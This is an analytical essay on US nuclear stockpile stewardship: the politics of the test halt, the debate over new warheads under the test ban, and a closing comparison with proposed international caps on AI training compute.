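Stockpile stewardship did not save money, so the case for it depends on whether it reduced the other drawbacks of halting tests, especially the loss of political support at home. The weapons laboratories, the armed forces and the Senate could each have made the halt hard to maintain. The programme satisfied the laboratories and the armed forces but not the Senate, which rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. The halt survived anyway, so something besides the substitutes must have kept it in place.

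### The bargain

Soon after taking office in January 1993, President Clinton ordered a review of how many nuclear tests the United States should carry out and whether it should support a comprehensive ban. Reis and colleagues describe a vigorous debate among the agencies. On 3 July Clinton said in a radio address that he was extending the moratorium and that the government would "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in its weapons. He made this decision before anyone had designed the substitutes.

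Six senior managers from the weapons laboratories, two from each, designed the stewardship program under Victor Reis at the Department of Energy. They recommended a major new facility for each laboratory: the fusion laser NIF for Livermore, the X-ray machine DARHT for Los Alamos and a microsystems complex for Sandia. Each facility enlarged a project that the laboratory already had under way, and each laboratory would also get its own supercomputer. The planners wanted the machines to solve technical problems and to show other governments that American weapons scientists had kept their skills.

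When Clinton endorsed a zero-yield treaty on 11 August 1995, the White House said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent "without nuclear testing". The directors were vouching for a plan, since Los Alamos had not finished DARHT and Livermore would not open NIF for another fourteen years.

Clinton made the plan part of the terms on which he asked the Senate to ratify the treaty. He promised to maintain the stewardship programme, modern laboratories and the ability to test, and to improve monitoring of other countries and intelligence on their weapons. If his secretaries of defence and energy could not vouch for a critical warhead, he would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to leave the treaty under its "supreme national interests" clause.

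The Pentagon wanted this exit partly because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000), its officials feared that Washington would lack the will to withdraw and test even if stewardship uncovered a serious fault. Clinton's directive required yearly certification largely to calm that fear. Named officials have to put their judgement in writing, so bad news should reach the president whatever the political mood. Reis told the magazine that the "nub of the issue" was whether political pressure not to test would override technical and military judgement.

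These terms gave the laboratory directors considerable power over the halt. If they had declined to vouch for a critical warhead, that would have started a process that could end in a nuclear test. They had also said that the programme would fail without steady funding. Mello, Lichterman and Weida's charge that the budget bought the laboratories' consent is therefore plausible.

Much of the circumstantial evidence fits their view. The laboratories' managers wrote the plan, and every laboratory gained a large machine from it. One of the six managers, George Miller of Livermore, had spoken in 1992 against further limits on testing. But Reis and colleagues describe the programme as an answer to a technical problem and mention no trade.

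Both accounts may be true, because people who had always relied on tests could sincerely believe they needed new instruments. Bruce Tarter, then Livermore's director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the question was whether the laboratories could "keep from fooling ourselves about how good we are". He thought they could with the new facilities and had no chance without them. Whatever their motives, the directors gave their assurance only after they were promised the programme, and nothing in the record shows they would have given it for less.

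### Did the programme cause the halt?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim.

| Year | The halt | The substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress imposes a moratorium after the last American test | No programme exists |
| 1993 | Clinton extends the moratorium | He asks for "other means", and laboratory managers start to plan |
| 1995 | The United States backs a zero-yield treaty | The laboratory directors give their assurance |
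| 1999 | The Senate rejects the treaty | NIF is late and over budget, and DARHT is half finished |
| 2009 | The halt has lasted almost 17 years | NIF opens |
| 2022 | The halt has lasted 30 years | NIF ignites a capsule for the first time |

Stewardship cannot have caused the moratorium, because Congress imposed it before the programme existed. It more plausibly influenced Clinton's 1995 decision to seek a treaty banning nuclear tests of every size. He could have sought one that allowed very small nuclear explosions, and if the weapons laboratory directors had doubted stewardship, they would have had strong grounds to ask for that. Their assurance that it could work made the full ban easier to choose.

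The programme failed its first big political test in October 1999, when a majority of senators voted against the treaty, which needed two-thirds in favour. Six former secretaries of defence opposed it. Former national security advisers Brent Scowcroft and Henry Kissinger and former CIA director John Deutch wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the scientific case for doing without tests "simply has not been made", and that the programme was "not sufficiently mature" to judge as an alternative to testing. Reis and colleagues concede that such doubts were arguably justified at the time.

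James Schlesinger, who had run both the defence and the energy departments, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the laboratory directors themselves had reported a slow loss of confidence since 1992 as the weapons aged. He thought stewardship might begin to stop the decline when it matured in about 2010, but that nobody could say how far confidence would have fallen by then.

Doubts about stewardship were only part of the reason for the defeat. The magazine reports that senators hardly discussed the programme in their debate, although its adequacy was an underlying issue in the vote. Reis thought the treaty failed because nobody had debated it together with Clinton's safeguards. A senior Republican staff member said that people who could not follow the technical issues became anxious, then distrustful, and then opposed the treaty. Ernest Moniz, then the energy department's under secretary,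 agreed that members of Congress found it very hard to judge the programme independently. Legislators can easily understand a nuclear test, because the weapon either explodes as predicted or does not, but to accept a simulation they have to trust the people who run it.

Most lawmakers went on supporting the moratorium after the vote, and the same Republican staff member said that "almost no one" wanted to argue for a return to testing. This suggests that the halt did not depend on faith in the substitutes. Congress was not firmly committed to paying for them either, as the House had just tried to cut $600 million from the programme's budget of about $4.5 billion. The treaty never got a second vote. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, the first Trump administration declared that it would not seek ratification.

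The programme may have mattered more afterwards, because it gave the directors a basis for certifying the weapons each year. If a director had reported a fault that only a nuclear test could resolve, the debate would have changed, but none did. This is weaker evidence for the programme than it looks, because the National Academies found that repairs to deployed warheads had seldom needed tests even when tests were allowed. Some of the most expensive machines also arrived too late to help with the early certifications. However, the CISAC comment reports that senior officials at Los Alamos and Sandia said in 2013 that they saw no need for tests as long as the programme had funding. They also said the programme had explained things about nuclear explosions that testing alone had not.

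### Other reasons to stay stopped

India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998 either, and neither has a stewardship programme on anything like the American scale.

The United States also has an interest in stopping other countries from testing. Its test record is the largest and most detailed, and a CISAC author argues that renewed testing would let rivals narrow this lead. China in particular could use tests to develop lighter and more sophisticated warheads for its long-range missiles.

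The United States' lead in the number of tests cannot explain why it stopped when it did, because it already had that lead in the 1970s and 1980s and kept testing. The lead does explain why many American officials don't want to reopen the competition. It also gives China a reason to test, so something else must be restraining China, if it has in fact stopped.

The end of new weapon designs fits the timing much better. Most tests had served to develop new weapons, and the Bush administration ended that work before the moratorium. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the decision to 1989, when the pit factory closed, while Reis and colleagues date the end of all warhead production to 1992. Either way, the main reason for testing had gone before stewardship existed. If this explanation is right, pressure to test should return when the government again wants designs that depart from tested ones,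 as it may under the present modernisation programme.

The halt has probably lasted mainly because governments fear how others would respond to a test. Russia, for example, has promised to test if the United States does. A government that broke the halt would learn from its own tests, but other countries would then test too. The United States would lose the most because its rivals have more left to learn. This deterrent can work without a treaty in force, but each government has to believe that the others have really stopped.

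The halt also has public support. *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* (Kimball 2025) cites a 2024 University of Maryland survey in which 75 per cent of Americans supported the global moratorium. Nevada's legislature voted unanimously in May 2025 to back it. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, but the Nevada vote was bipartisan. The CISAC author notes that greater Las Vegas, about 65 miles from the test site, has more than three times as many people as in 1992. Kimball also argues that American support for the CTBT was crucial in persuading other states to extend the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. A return to testing would therefore put at risk an agreement that matters to Washington for other reasons.

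The United States would probably have stopped testing in the 1990s even with a much smaller programme. The substitutes mattered more in keeping the laboratories and the armed forces from campaigning against the halt. Both could have opposed it with more authority than anyone else, and the government gave the laboratories reasons not to by offering them work, money and a formal say.

### Trump's order

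On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the defence department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Both are meant to carry nuclear warheads, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Nuclear tests are also the job of NNSA, not the defence department.

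His officials interpreted the order differently. In a clip played on the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), Vice President Vance said that the arsenal sometimes needs testing to make sure it works, then added that the government knows it does. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as calling a resumption of testing "very responsible" and likely to reduce the chance of nuclear conflict. Two days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said that the government was planning "system tests" of a weapon's other parts, with no nuclear explosion.

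On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against a yearly United Nations resolution supporting the moratorium and the CTBT, which Kimball says it had never done before. Members of Congress introduced bills to block a resumption. The energy department and NNSA told the White House in private, as they had said in public, that tests were unnecessary.

The argument continued inside the administration in 2026. In March Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground nuclear tests. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026), he repeated the American charge that Russia and China have carried out underground nuclear explosions and said this created an "intolerable disadvantage". Both governments deny the charge, and some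 outside experts dispute it.

In May Wright told senators that the laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile based on non-explosive testing. TASS quoted him as saying "I think our arsenal is ready to go," but he added that the president might have "other reasons" to order a nuclear test. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, said that his agency carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year and that adversaries do not doubt American weapons. TASS reports that Williams opposes resuming nuclear tests and is ready to advise the White House against them. TASS has an interest in publishing such quotations, but they come from a public hearing.

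At a Strategic Command symposium in Omaha, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the fullest case for preparing to test. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports his argument that suspected covert Chinese tests justify American preparations to test on an equal basis, alongside efforts towards future arms control. In his view, testing, arms control, modernisation and deterrence reinforce one another.

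Earlier pressure to test had also come from politicians rather than laboratory directors. The first Trump administration discussed a test in 2020, as former national security adviser John Bolton later confirmed. His successor, Robert O'Brien, called in 2024 for renewed testing as part of the competition with Russia and China.

No decision to carry out a nuclear explosion had become public by late November 2026. The government could not have acted on one quickly, because the Biden administration had kept the 1997 goal of being able to test within three years of an order.

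### The argument that remains

In 1999 the strongest argument for keeping the option to test was that the warheads might not work. Some critics outside government, such as Schneider, still make this argument, but the officials responsible for the weapons now reject it, including those serving a president who ordered testing. Even Wright had to look for "other reasons". Stewardship largely removed the argument from official debate. That matters because, under Clinton's terms, loss of confidence in a critical warhead was the agreed ground for leaving the treaty.

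But the State Department's argument is about other countries' weapons. Certifying American warheads can't show whether Russia or China has tested, or what they learned from testing. If a government believes its rivals are breaking a rule it obeys, better simulations of its own weapons will not convince it that the rule is fair.

The evidence for the charge is hard for outsiders to weigh. In 2019 a reporter pressed General Robert Ashley, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, on whether Russia was carrying out hydronuclear tests. Ashley answered that Russia had "the capability to do it", a much weaker claim than saying that it was. Kimball states flatly that no other country is conducting nuclear explosive tests, but that also goes further than the evidence allows, since the smallest explosions are very hard to detect.

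Even if the charge is true, that does not mean the United States should test. Matching Russian hydronuclear tests would probably bring little, since Kimball sees no significant military value in them for advanced nuclear states. Larger Chinese tests would matter more, because China has conducted so few tests and would learn more from each. An American test in reply would not undo what China had learned, and it would free China to test openly and at full size. Matching other countries' tests could therefore leave the United States worse off, though a government might still accept that loss to show that it will not keep to a halt that others break.

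The substitute experiments that reassure American officials about their own weapons also help keep other governments suspicious. China, Russia and the United States all carry out weapons experiments at their old test sites, and each keeps some ability to resume testing there. From outside, a subcritical experiment looks much like a very small nuclear explosion. Kimball warns that one state could mistake another's permitted work for a forbidden test, or cite it as an excuse, and Russia has raised concerns about American activities in Nevada.

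Better detection and access to the sites would help with this problem. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that engineers placed the explosive in a big cavity about 1,000 feet down, because a cavity muffles seismic waves and a state could use one to hide a test.

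Access to nuclear sites depends on governments. In October the United States was pressing China for reciprocal visits (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Kang reports no concrete agreement in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*.

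The CTBT provides for inspection of a suspected site, but until the treaty is in force its inspectors can only practise. That same month about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practising an inspection in Namibia, searching for evidence that the organisers had planted. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, described the exercise to the Kommersant journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

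## Did the substitutes let weapons development continue under the ban?

Stewardship has helped the United States give old warheads new military uses and start work on new warheads without a nuclear test. But as far as the public record shows, every American warhead that has entered service since 1992 uses nuclear parts whose basic design the country had already tested. Critics see this work as a way around the treaty, while defenders see the dependence on old tests as proof that the ban still constrains the laboratories.

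### The charge of evasion

The critics base their argument on the CTBT's preamble, which presents an end to nuclear explosions as a disarmament measure because it limits the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons and stops states from developing advanced new kinds. Prager and Córdova Carrizales argue that the ban's purpose was to limit what states learn from testing, and that the United States now learns more about nuclear explosions from laboratory science than it did from the explosions themselves. They therefore call stewardship a "test-ban work-around" that breaks the spirit of the treaty.

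The main evidence offered about learning is a remark by Jon Maienschein, a former head of explosives research at Livermore, that scientists once watched explosives blow up and now study their chemistry and ageing. But he was talking about chemical explosives, which the laboratories could always test freely. His remark shows that scientists know more about these explosives than they did, but it doesn't show that they could do without a nuclear test of a new design.

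The change in the programme's purpose is better evidence. The *Stockpile stewardship program strategy* (1994) aimed to keep the existing stockpile working by preserving facilities and skills and improving understanding of weapon physics. Prager and Córdova Carrizales quote its statement that "No new weapons are being designed", but note that it also sought scientific breakthroughs that could supply new design ideas later. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, rejected a rigid policy of "no new nuclear capabilities". The laboratories could follow the new policy with the lasers, computers and X-ray machines they already had.

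Critics could also cite John Hopson, who managed weapons computing at Los Alamos and told a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1996 that simulations for assessing the stockpile would probably be harder than those needed to design new weapons. A crack or a corroded patch makes a warhead lopsided, so a code has to simulate the explosion in three dimensions, while a designer can start from a symmetrical shape. If Hopson was right, a laboratory that can assess an old, damaged warhead has more than enough computing power to design a new one, though it would still lack a way to check the new design as a whole.

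Paine and McKinzie were more concerned about other countries. In *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (1998; shorter version in *Science & Global Security*), they argue that the ban's main benefit is to stop more states from developing efficient fission bombs, boosted weapons and two-stage weapons. They feared that stewardship research would make these weapons easier to develop, because the laboratories did much of it in the open and wanted foreigners to notice. Stephen Younger, who directed weapons technology at Los Alamos, had written that scientists should demonstrate their skill at conferences and in journals, since they could no longer do so through nuclear tests.

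Paine and McKinzie described an American plasma physics conference in November 1997 where scientists from nuclear weapons laboratories, some working with outside colleagues, gave 60 per cent of the invited talks on the kind of fusion that NIF pursues and every talk in the sessions on hohlraums. Robert Cauble of Livermore compared laser measurements of beryllium under extreme pressure with data from nuclear tests and found that they agreed. He and his colleagues then published the comparison, so foreign physicists could check their own calculations against some results of American nuclear tests.

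Paine and McKinzie accepted that politics would decide whether a state turned such knowledge into weapons. Later events give their warning little direct support. North Korea, the only state known to have become a nuclear power since they wrote, relied on six nuclear tests of its own. Published physics may have helped it or others in ways outsiders cannot trace.

Before the treaty existed, JASON's review *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan, Cornwall and colleagues, 1994) supported a strong programme but warned that other nations might think the United States was using it to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons". JASON expected this suspicion mainly from less technologically advanced countries, which would find it harder to see how much a lack of tests limits weapon design. It recommended restraint, foreign collaboration and declassifying as much of the work as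 possible.

That remedy would have increased the risk that worried Paine and McKinzie, because open research reassures other governments about American intentions but also gives them some of the physics. JASON proposed protecting the most sensitive material, such as details of primaries and the critical parts of weapons codes. But it also noted that the designers of the first American bombs had no more computing power than a pocket calculator has today.

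India soon showed that the suspicion was real, but its objection in Geneva went beyond stewardship. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would accept no limit on its capability while other states refused to take on an obligation to eliminate their nuclear weapons. A treaty that also closed the laboratories would not have met that demand. Mello, Lichterman and Weida report that India later cited the American programme as one justification for its own nuclear tests. India had other reasons to test, so this does not show that stewardship changed its decision.

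### What the ban still prevents

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but not laboratory research or the design of new warheads, and most states accepted the text after India had objected to that omission. Even the preamble gives the defenders some support, because it says that ending explosions will constrain weapons development but does not promise to stop development by other means. The critics can answer that this statement becomes false if laboratory work cancels the effect. The dispute then depends on how much the lack of explosions still holds back a state with modern laboratories.

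In 1997, Mosher expected the ban to considerably reduce the laboratories' ability to build new types of weapons, because they could not prove that the weapons worked.

The next three decades matched his forecast. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025) collects essays by the directors of the three weapons laboratories, including Thom Mason of Los Alamos, who calculates that the United States added an average of two new weapon systems a year between 1950 and 1989. In the late 1960s, its engineers took a short-range missile and its warhead from concept to service in about five years. Extending the life of an old warhead now takes 10 to 12 years.

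The test ban was not the only cause, since the government had also stopped ordering new designs. In the five years before JASON's 1994 review, the number of people designing primaries at Livermore fell from 23 to 14, and the number designing secondaries fell from 27 to 15. That decline began while the United States was still testing. Mason also blames the loss of factories and of close contact between the laboratories and the armed forces, though he is arguing for more work for his own laboratory.

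Some of the critics' arguments support Mosher. Mello, Lichterman and Weida complain that stewardship gives the laboratories greater design powers than they had before the treaty, but they also argue that untested innovations will weaken confidence in the stockpile. If confidence falls whenever designers innovate without a test, the substitutes are a poor way to develop weapons. The two complaints are compatible only if the government is willing to deploy warheads that it cannot fully trust. Prager and Córdova Carrizales think that it might deploy them, and that officials would then press for nuclear tests to check the new designs. In that case the substitutes would weaken the ban and then help to end it.

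### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The clearest American attempt to build a new warhead without testing it was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme Congress started in 2004. JASON had sketched the idea ten years earlier, suggesting that the country might one day bring back robust designs it had already tested and build them with modern methods. Such warheads would give up the Cold War aim of getting the highest possible yield for a given weight.

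When Congress funded the programme for 2006, its appropriators required any new design to "stay within the design parameters validated by past nuclear tests". The warhead also had to serve the same military purposes as those already deployed. Los Alamos and Livermore drew up competing designs, and in March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's, partly because it was closer to tested weapons. It was based on a warhead tested in the 1980s but never deployed. Bruce Goodwin, who led the design, said that the primary had gone through several tests.

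The new warhead would have differed from the tested one in some ways. The designers planned larger margins throughout and probably a substitute for beryllium, a toxic metal in many older primaries. They also wanted explosives that are very hard to set off by accident, and safety and security features that engineers cannot add to an existing weapon. Officials said it would be larger and more stable than current warheads, but slightly less powerful.

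Supporters argued that a simpler warhead with more margin would be easier to vouch for than an old one with many small repairs. Sidney Drell, who had chaired JASON's 1994 review, and the former ambassador James Goodby did not believe that untested designs could be more reliable than an arsenal based on more than a thousand tests. Their argument is weaker against a warhead whose primary had already been tested, but it does apply to changes from the tested design. Other opponents thought the programme would anger allies and make it harder to persuade other states to give up nuclear weapons.

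An advisory task force to the energy secretary had proposed still greater flexibility, with laboratories and factories able to design a new weapon in 36 months and, if necessary, conduct an underground test within 18 months. The full advisory board rejected its recommendations on the replacement warhead because the task force had not considered their effect on non-proliferation. Congress then refused to fund the programme in its 2008 budget, and a defence law barred work beyond the study of design and cost. President Obama's first budget ended the remaining work.

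The programme ended for political reasons rather than because of a physics problem, so the laboratories never had to certify the warhead, and nobody knows whether they could have done so with confidence. France has put two warheads of this general kind into service.

The test ban still affected the design. Without a test, designers had to cover the uncertainty of each change with extra margin, which usually makes a warhead heavier, larger or less powerful. During the Cold War they had tested mainly to avoid that trade-off. The replacement warhead would have been new and easier to maintain, but worse by the standard that drove the arms race.

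### New uses for tested designs

While Congress was refusing a new warhead, it kept paying for changes to old ones, and some of these changes gave the armed forces new options. Mason cites the W76-2 and the B61-13, which he describes as relatively cheap and quick because the laboratories took advantage of rebuilding programmes already under way.

The W76-2 is a low-yield version of a submarine missile warhead and has been in service since about 2020. Outside specialists generally think engineers made it by disabling the secondary, so that only the primary explodes. If so, the United States had already produced its nuclear explosion many times in tests, as the first stage of a larger one. The B61-13 is a more powerful relative of the B61-12 bomb, and the first one was built in 2025.

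The B61-12 has a guided tail that makes it more accurate than the older bombs it replaces, so a smaller explosion can destroy the same target. Paine pointed out in 2004 that satellite guidance could make up for a lower yield against most targets. This is a qualitative improvement in the ordinary sense of the preamble's words, but a ban on nuclear explosions could not have prevented it because the tail has nothing to do with nuclear physics.

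Whether these weapons breach the treaty's spirit depends on what the ban was for. If it was meant to keep states from facing new weapons, the W76-2 breaches its spirit, even though the warhead's primary is old. If it was meant only to end the search for new kinds of nuclear explosion, the W76-2 is consistent with it.

### Designs under way in 2026

The laboratories are now working on warheads with larger design changes than the two recent modifications. The table compares these warheads with those modifications and with the warhead that Congress refused.

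| Warhead | What is new | Connection to past tests | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Replacement Warhead | Larger margins, safer materials | Based on a design tested in the 1980s | Abandoned in 2009 |
| W76-2 | Low yield on a submarine missile | Uses parts of a tested warhead | In service |
| B61-13 | Higher yield than the B61-12 | Member of a tested bomb family | In production |
| W87-1 | Newly made pits, updated features | Modified version of the tested W87 | In development |
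| W93 | New submarine warhead | Nuclear parts based on deployed or tested designs, according to NNSA | In development |
| Two concepts for rapid prototyping | Not public | Not public | Under study |

The W87-1 warhead is meant for the Sentinel, a land-based missile whose delays and rising costs have pushed back the warhead's flight tests. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, writes in Roberts's collection that Livermore and Sandia have found a way to keep the warhead on schedule by combining flight simulations, trials on other vehicles and radiation data from NIF. They expect to put off full-scale flight tests for several years. The laboratories are therefore using methods developed under the test ban to postpone tests that no treaty forbids but that are slow or inconvenient.

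The W93 is the first American warhead with a new number since the Cold War. When NNSA proposed it in 2020, the agency said the warhead would not need a nuclear test because its main nuclear parts would draw on weapons the United States had already deployed or tested. The Reliable Replacement Warhead relied on the same reasoning, but this time Congress has funded the work.

Much less is known about the two new concepts. Budil describes them only as the first candidates for a programme that would design, prototype and field weapons quickly. The administration's 2027 budget request includes money for such work.

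Budil also makes the boldest public claim for the substitutes, writing that codes checked against experiments and old tests allow confident predictions "even for configurations that have never been physically tested". She does not say how different from a tested warhead such a configuration could be. If she means a warhead with one altered part, the claim is close to what the laboratories already certify every year, but if she means a new kind of primary, NIF's early failures are a reason to doubt it.

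Budil credits stewardship with sustaining and modernising the stockpile without further nuclear tests, and the rest of the volume openly describes a change of purpose. In the summary, Roberts writes that stewardship "has given way to stockpile transformation". This supports the critics' view of what the laboratories now intend. But Roberts also concedes that after the Cold War the government organised the laboratories and factories to maintain weapons, not to design and produce new ones at scale. Whether they can now do so will become clearer when NNSA has to certify the W93.

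### Preserving and advancing

The same equipment may help a state maintain the weapons it already has or develop the new ones a ban was meant to prevent. With an X-ray machine, physicists can check that an old primary still implodes evenly after a repair, or find out whether a new shape does. An inspector who saw only the machine could not tell which they were doing. The two uses differ in how far the resulting warhead departs from earlier ones.

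Stewardship has worked well for preserving the arsenal, but only partly for advancing it. It has helped to produce new yields and new combinations of warhead and delivery system, and it has preserved the skills needed to return to new designs. This was deliberate, since JASON assumed from the start that the programme would keep the ability to design and build new weapons. No public evidence shows that the programme has yet put into service a nuclear explosive that differs greatly from a tested one.

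Critics have proposed programmes that would preserve warheads without advancing them. Paine favoured an engineering approach that would change the nuclear parts as little as possible. Prager and Córdova Carrizales think the most stabilising course would be to forgo tests and replace the present stewardship programme with a smaller effort to keep weapons safe and secure, accepting slightly less assurance of reliability. Such a programme would leave the laboratories less able to design new weapons, but it would depend on self-restraint, because the treaty gives other states no right to check what American designers are calculating.

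The record of past tests has so far limited the laboratories more than any rule about research. Each new design starts from that record, which cannot grow while the halt lasts. Faster computers and better experiments may let designers move further from it with the same confidence, but this becomes harder as people who took part in tests retire and small changes build up in each warhead.

The limit also affects states unequally. Paine and McKinzie listed the sources of weapons knowledge that different states could lawfully use. Non-nuclear states could use fusion lasers and many other experiments, but could get data from past nuclear explosions only by spying or as a gift from a nuclear power. Because the United States has by far the largest test record, the same lasers and computers would help Chinese or Indian designers much less than American ones.

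## What would a ban on AI training runs forbid, and what would it leave?

The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions but not laboratory research. No treaty or law bans AI training runs above a given size. Several groups have proposed one, but they disagree about how large a run to forbid, whether to also limit running finished models, and whether to restrict research.

### The proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is one of the most detailed draft treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that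 other states could join.

The draft sorts training runs by size. Anyone could carry out a run of up to 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars.

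Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would require any larger group of chips to move into a declared facility open to inspectors, so a secret run above the cap would be very slow.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could go on using these models, but the draft treats any further training of an older model as "post-training" and forbids it above 10²³ FLOP.

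Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. They dislike this part of their plan, but they think a limit on compute alone would let AI keep improving through better methods. The test-ban treaty has no such rule, so a treaty like theirs would answer much of the objection that India raised to it in 1996.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a far higher training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast anyone may run a model. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s at full capacity, and a machine running at that speed would reach the training cap in just under four months. Aguirre wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while allowing powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI". He would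 enforce the caps through law and through security features in the chips.

Another 2025 paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, focuses more on enforcement. It describes a "pause button" for large training runs that would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chips through the supply chain, and licensing and export rules.

An October 2026 working paper proposes a pause of about ten years that would rely even more heavily on hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Two of the paper's more than two dozen authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describe the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

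| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on running models |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for further training of older models | None on approved uses, but inspectors monitor large groups of chips |
| *Keep the Future Human*, March 2025 | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Inference-only chips, October 2026 | No new chips that can train models, for about ten years | Chips could be set to run approved models only |
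| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Pause above 10²⁵ FLOP until federal safety rules exist | Approval needed before deployment of advanced models |

### The political debate in late 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the act in the last row. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would also ban superintelligence permanently, create a federal department for AI and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* gives the 10²⁵ figure. The bill has not left committee. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

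People inside the companies have asked for something milder than a ban. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but doesn't call for a slowdown itself. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

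In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He proposes a law requiring tests, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

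The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the point about authoritarian states seems to apply only if America stops alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party. The distinction greatly affects what the United States would lose by pausing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

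Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development by regulation. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules. China has called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

### Why count operations?

Scher and colleagues would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can, however, estimate a training run's compute in advance, and inspectors can check it because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this dependence as a significant source of leverage.

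Even counting operations requires a rule, because computers can do arithmetic with more or fewer digits, and using fewer digits is faster. Under the draft treaty, the count is the plain total or the equivalent number of operations at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get under the cap by using fewer digits.

The total still measures only how much computation went into training. Two runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities if one uses better data or a better method, and a large run for a narrow purpose, such as driving a car, may do little to bring superintelligence closer. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and a limit on training doesn't cover that extra computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concludes that regulators should use training compute to pick out models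 for closer scrutiny, but should not choose safety measures based on it alone. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly calls such thresholds imperfect but among the best options available for finding models that may be risky.

That advice concerns regulation, where a poor estimate of risk leads to an unnecessary or missed review. Under a ban, it means forbidding a harmless model or permitting a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their cap low, accepting the risk of forbidding too much.

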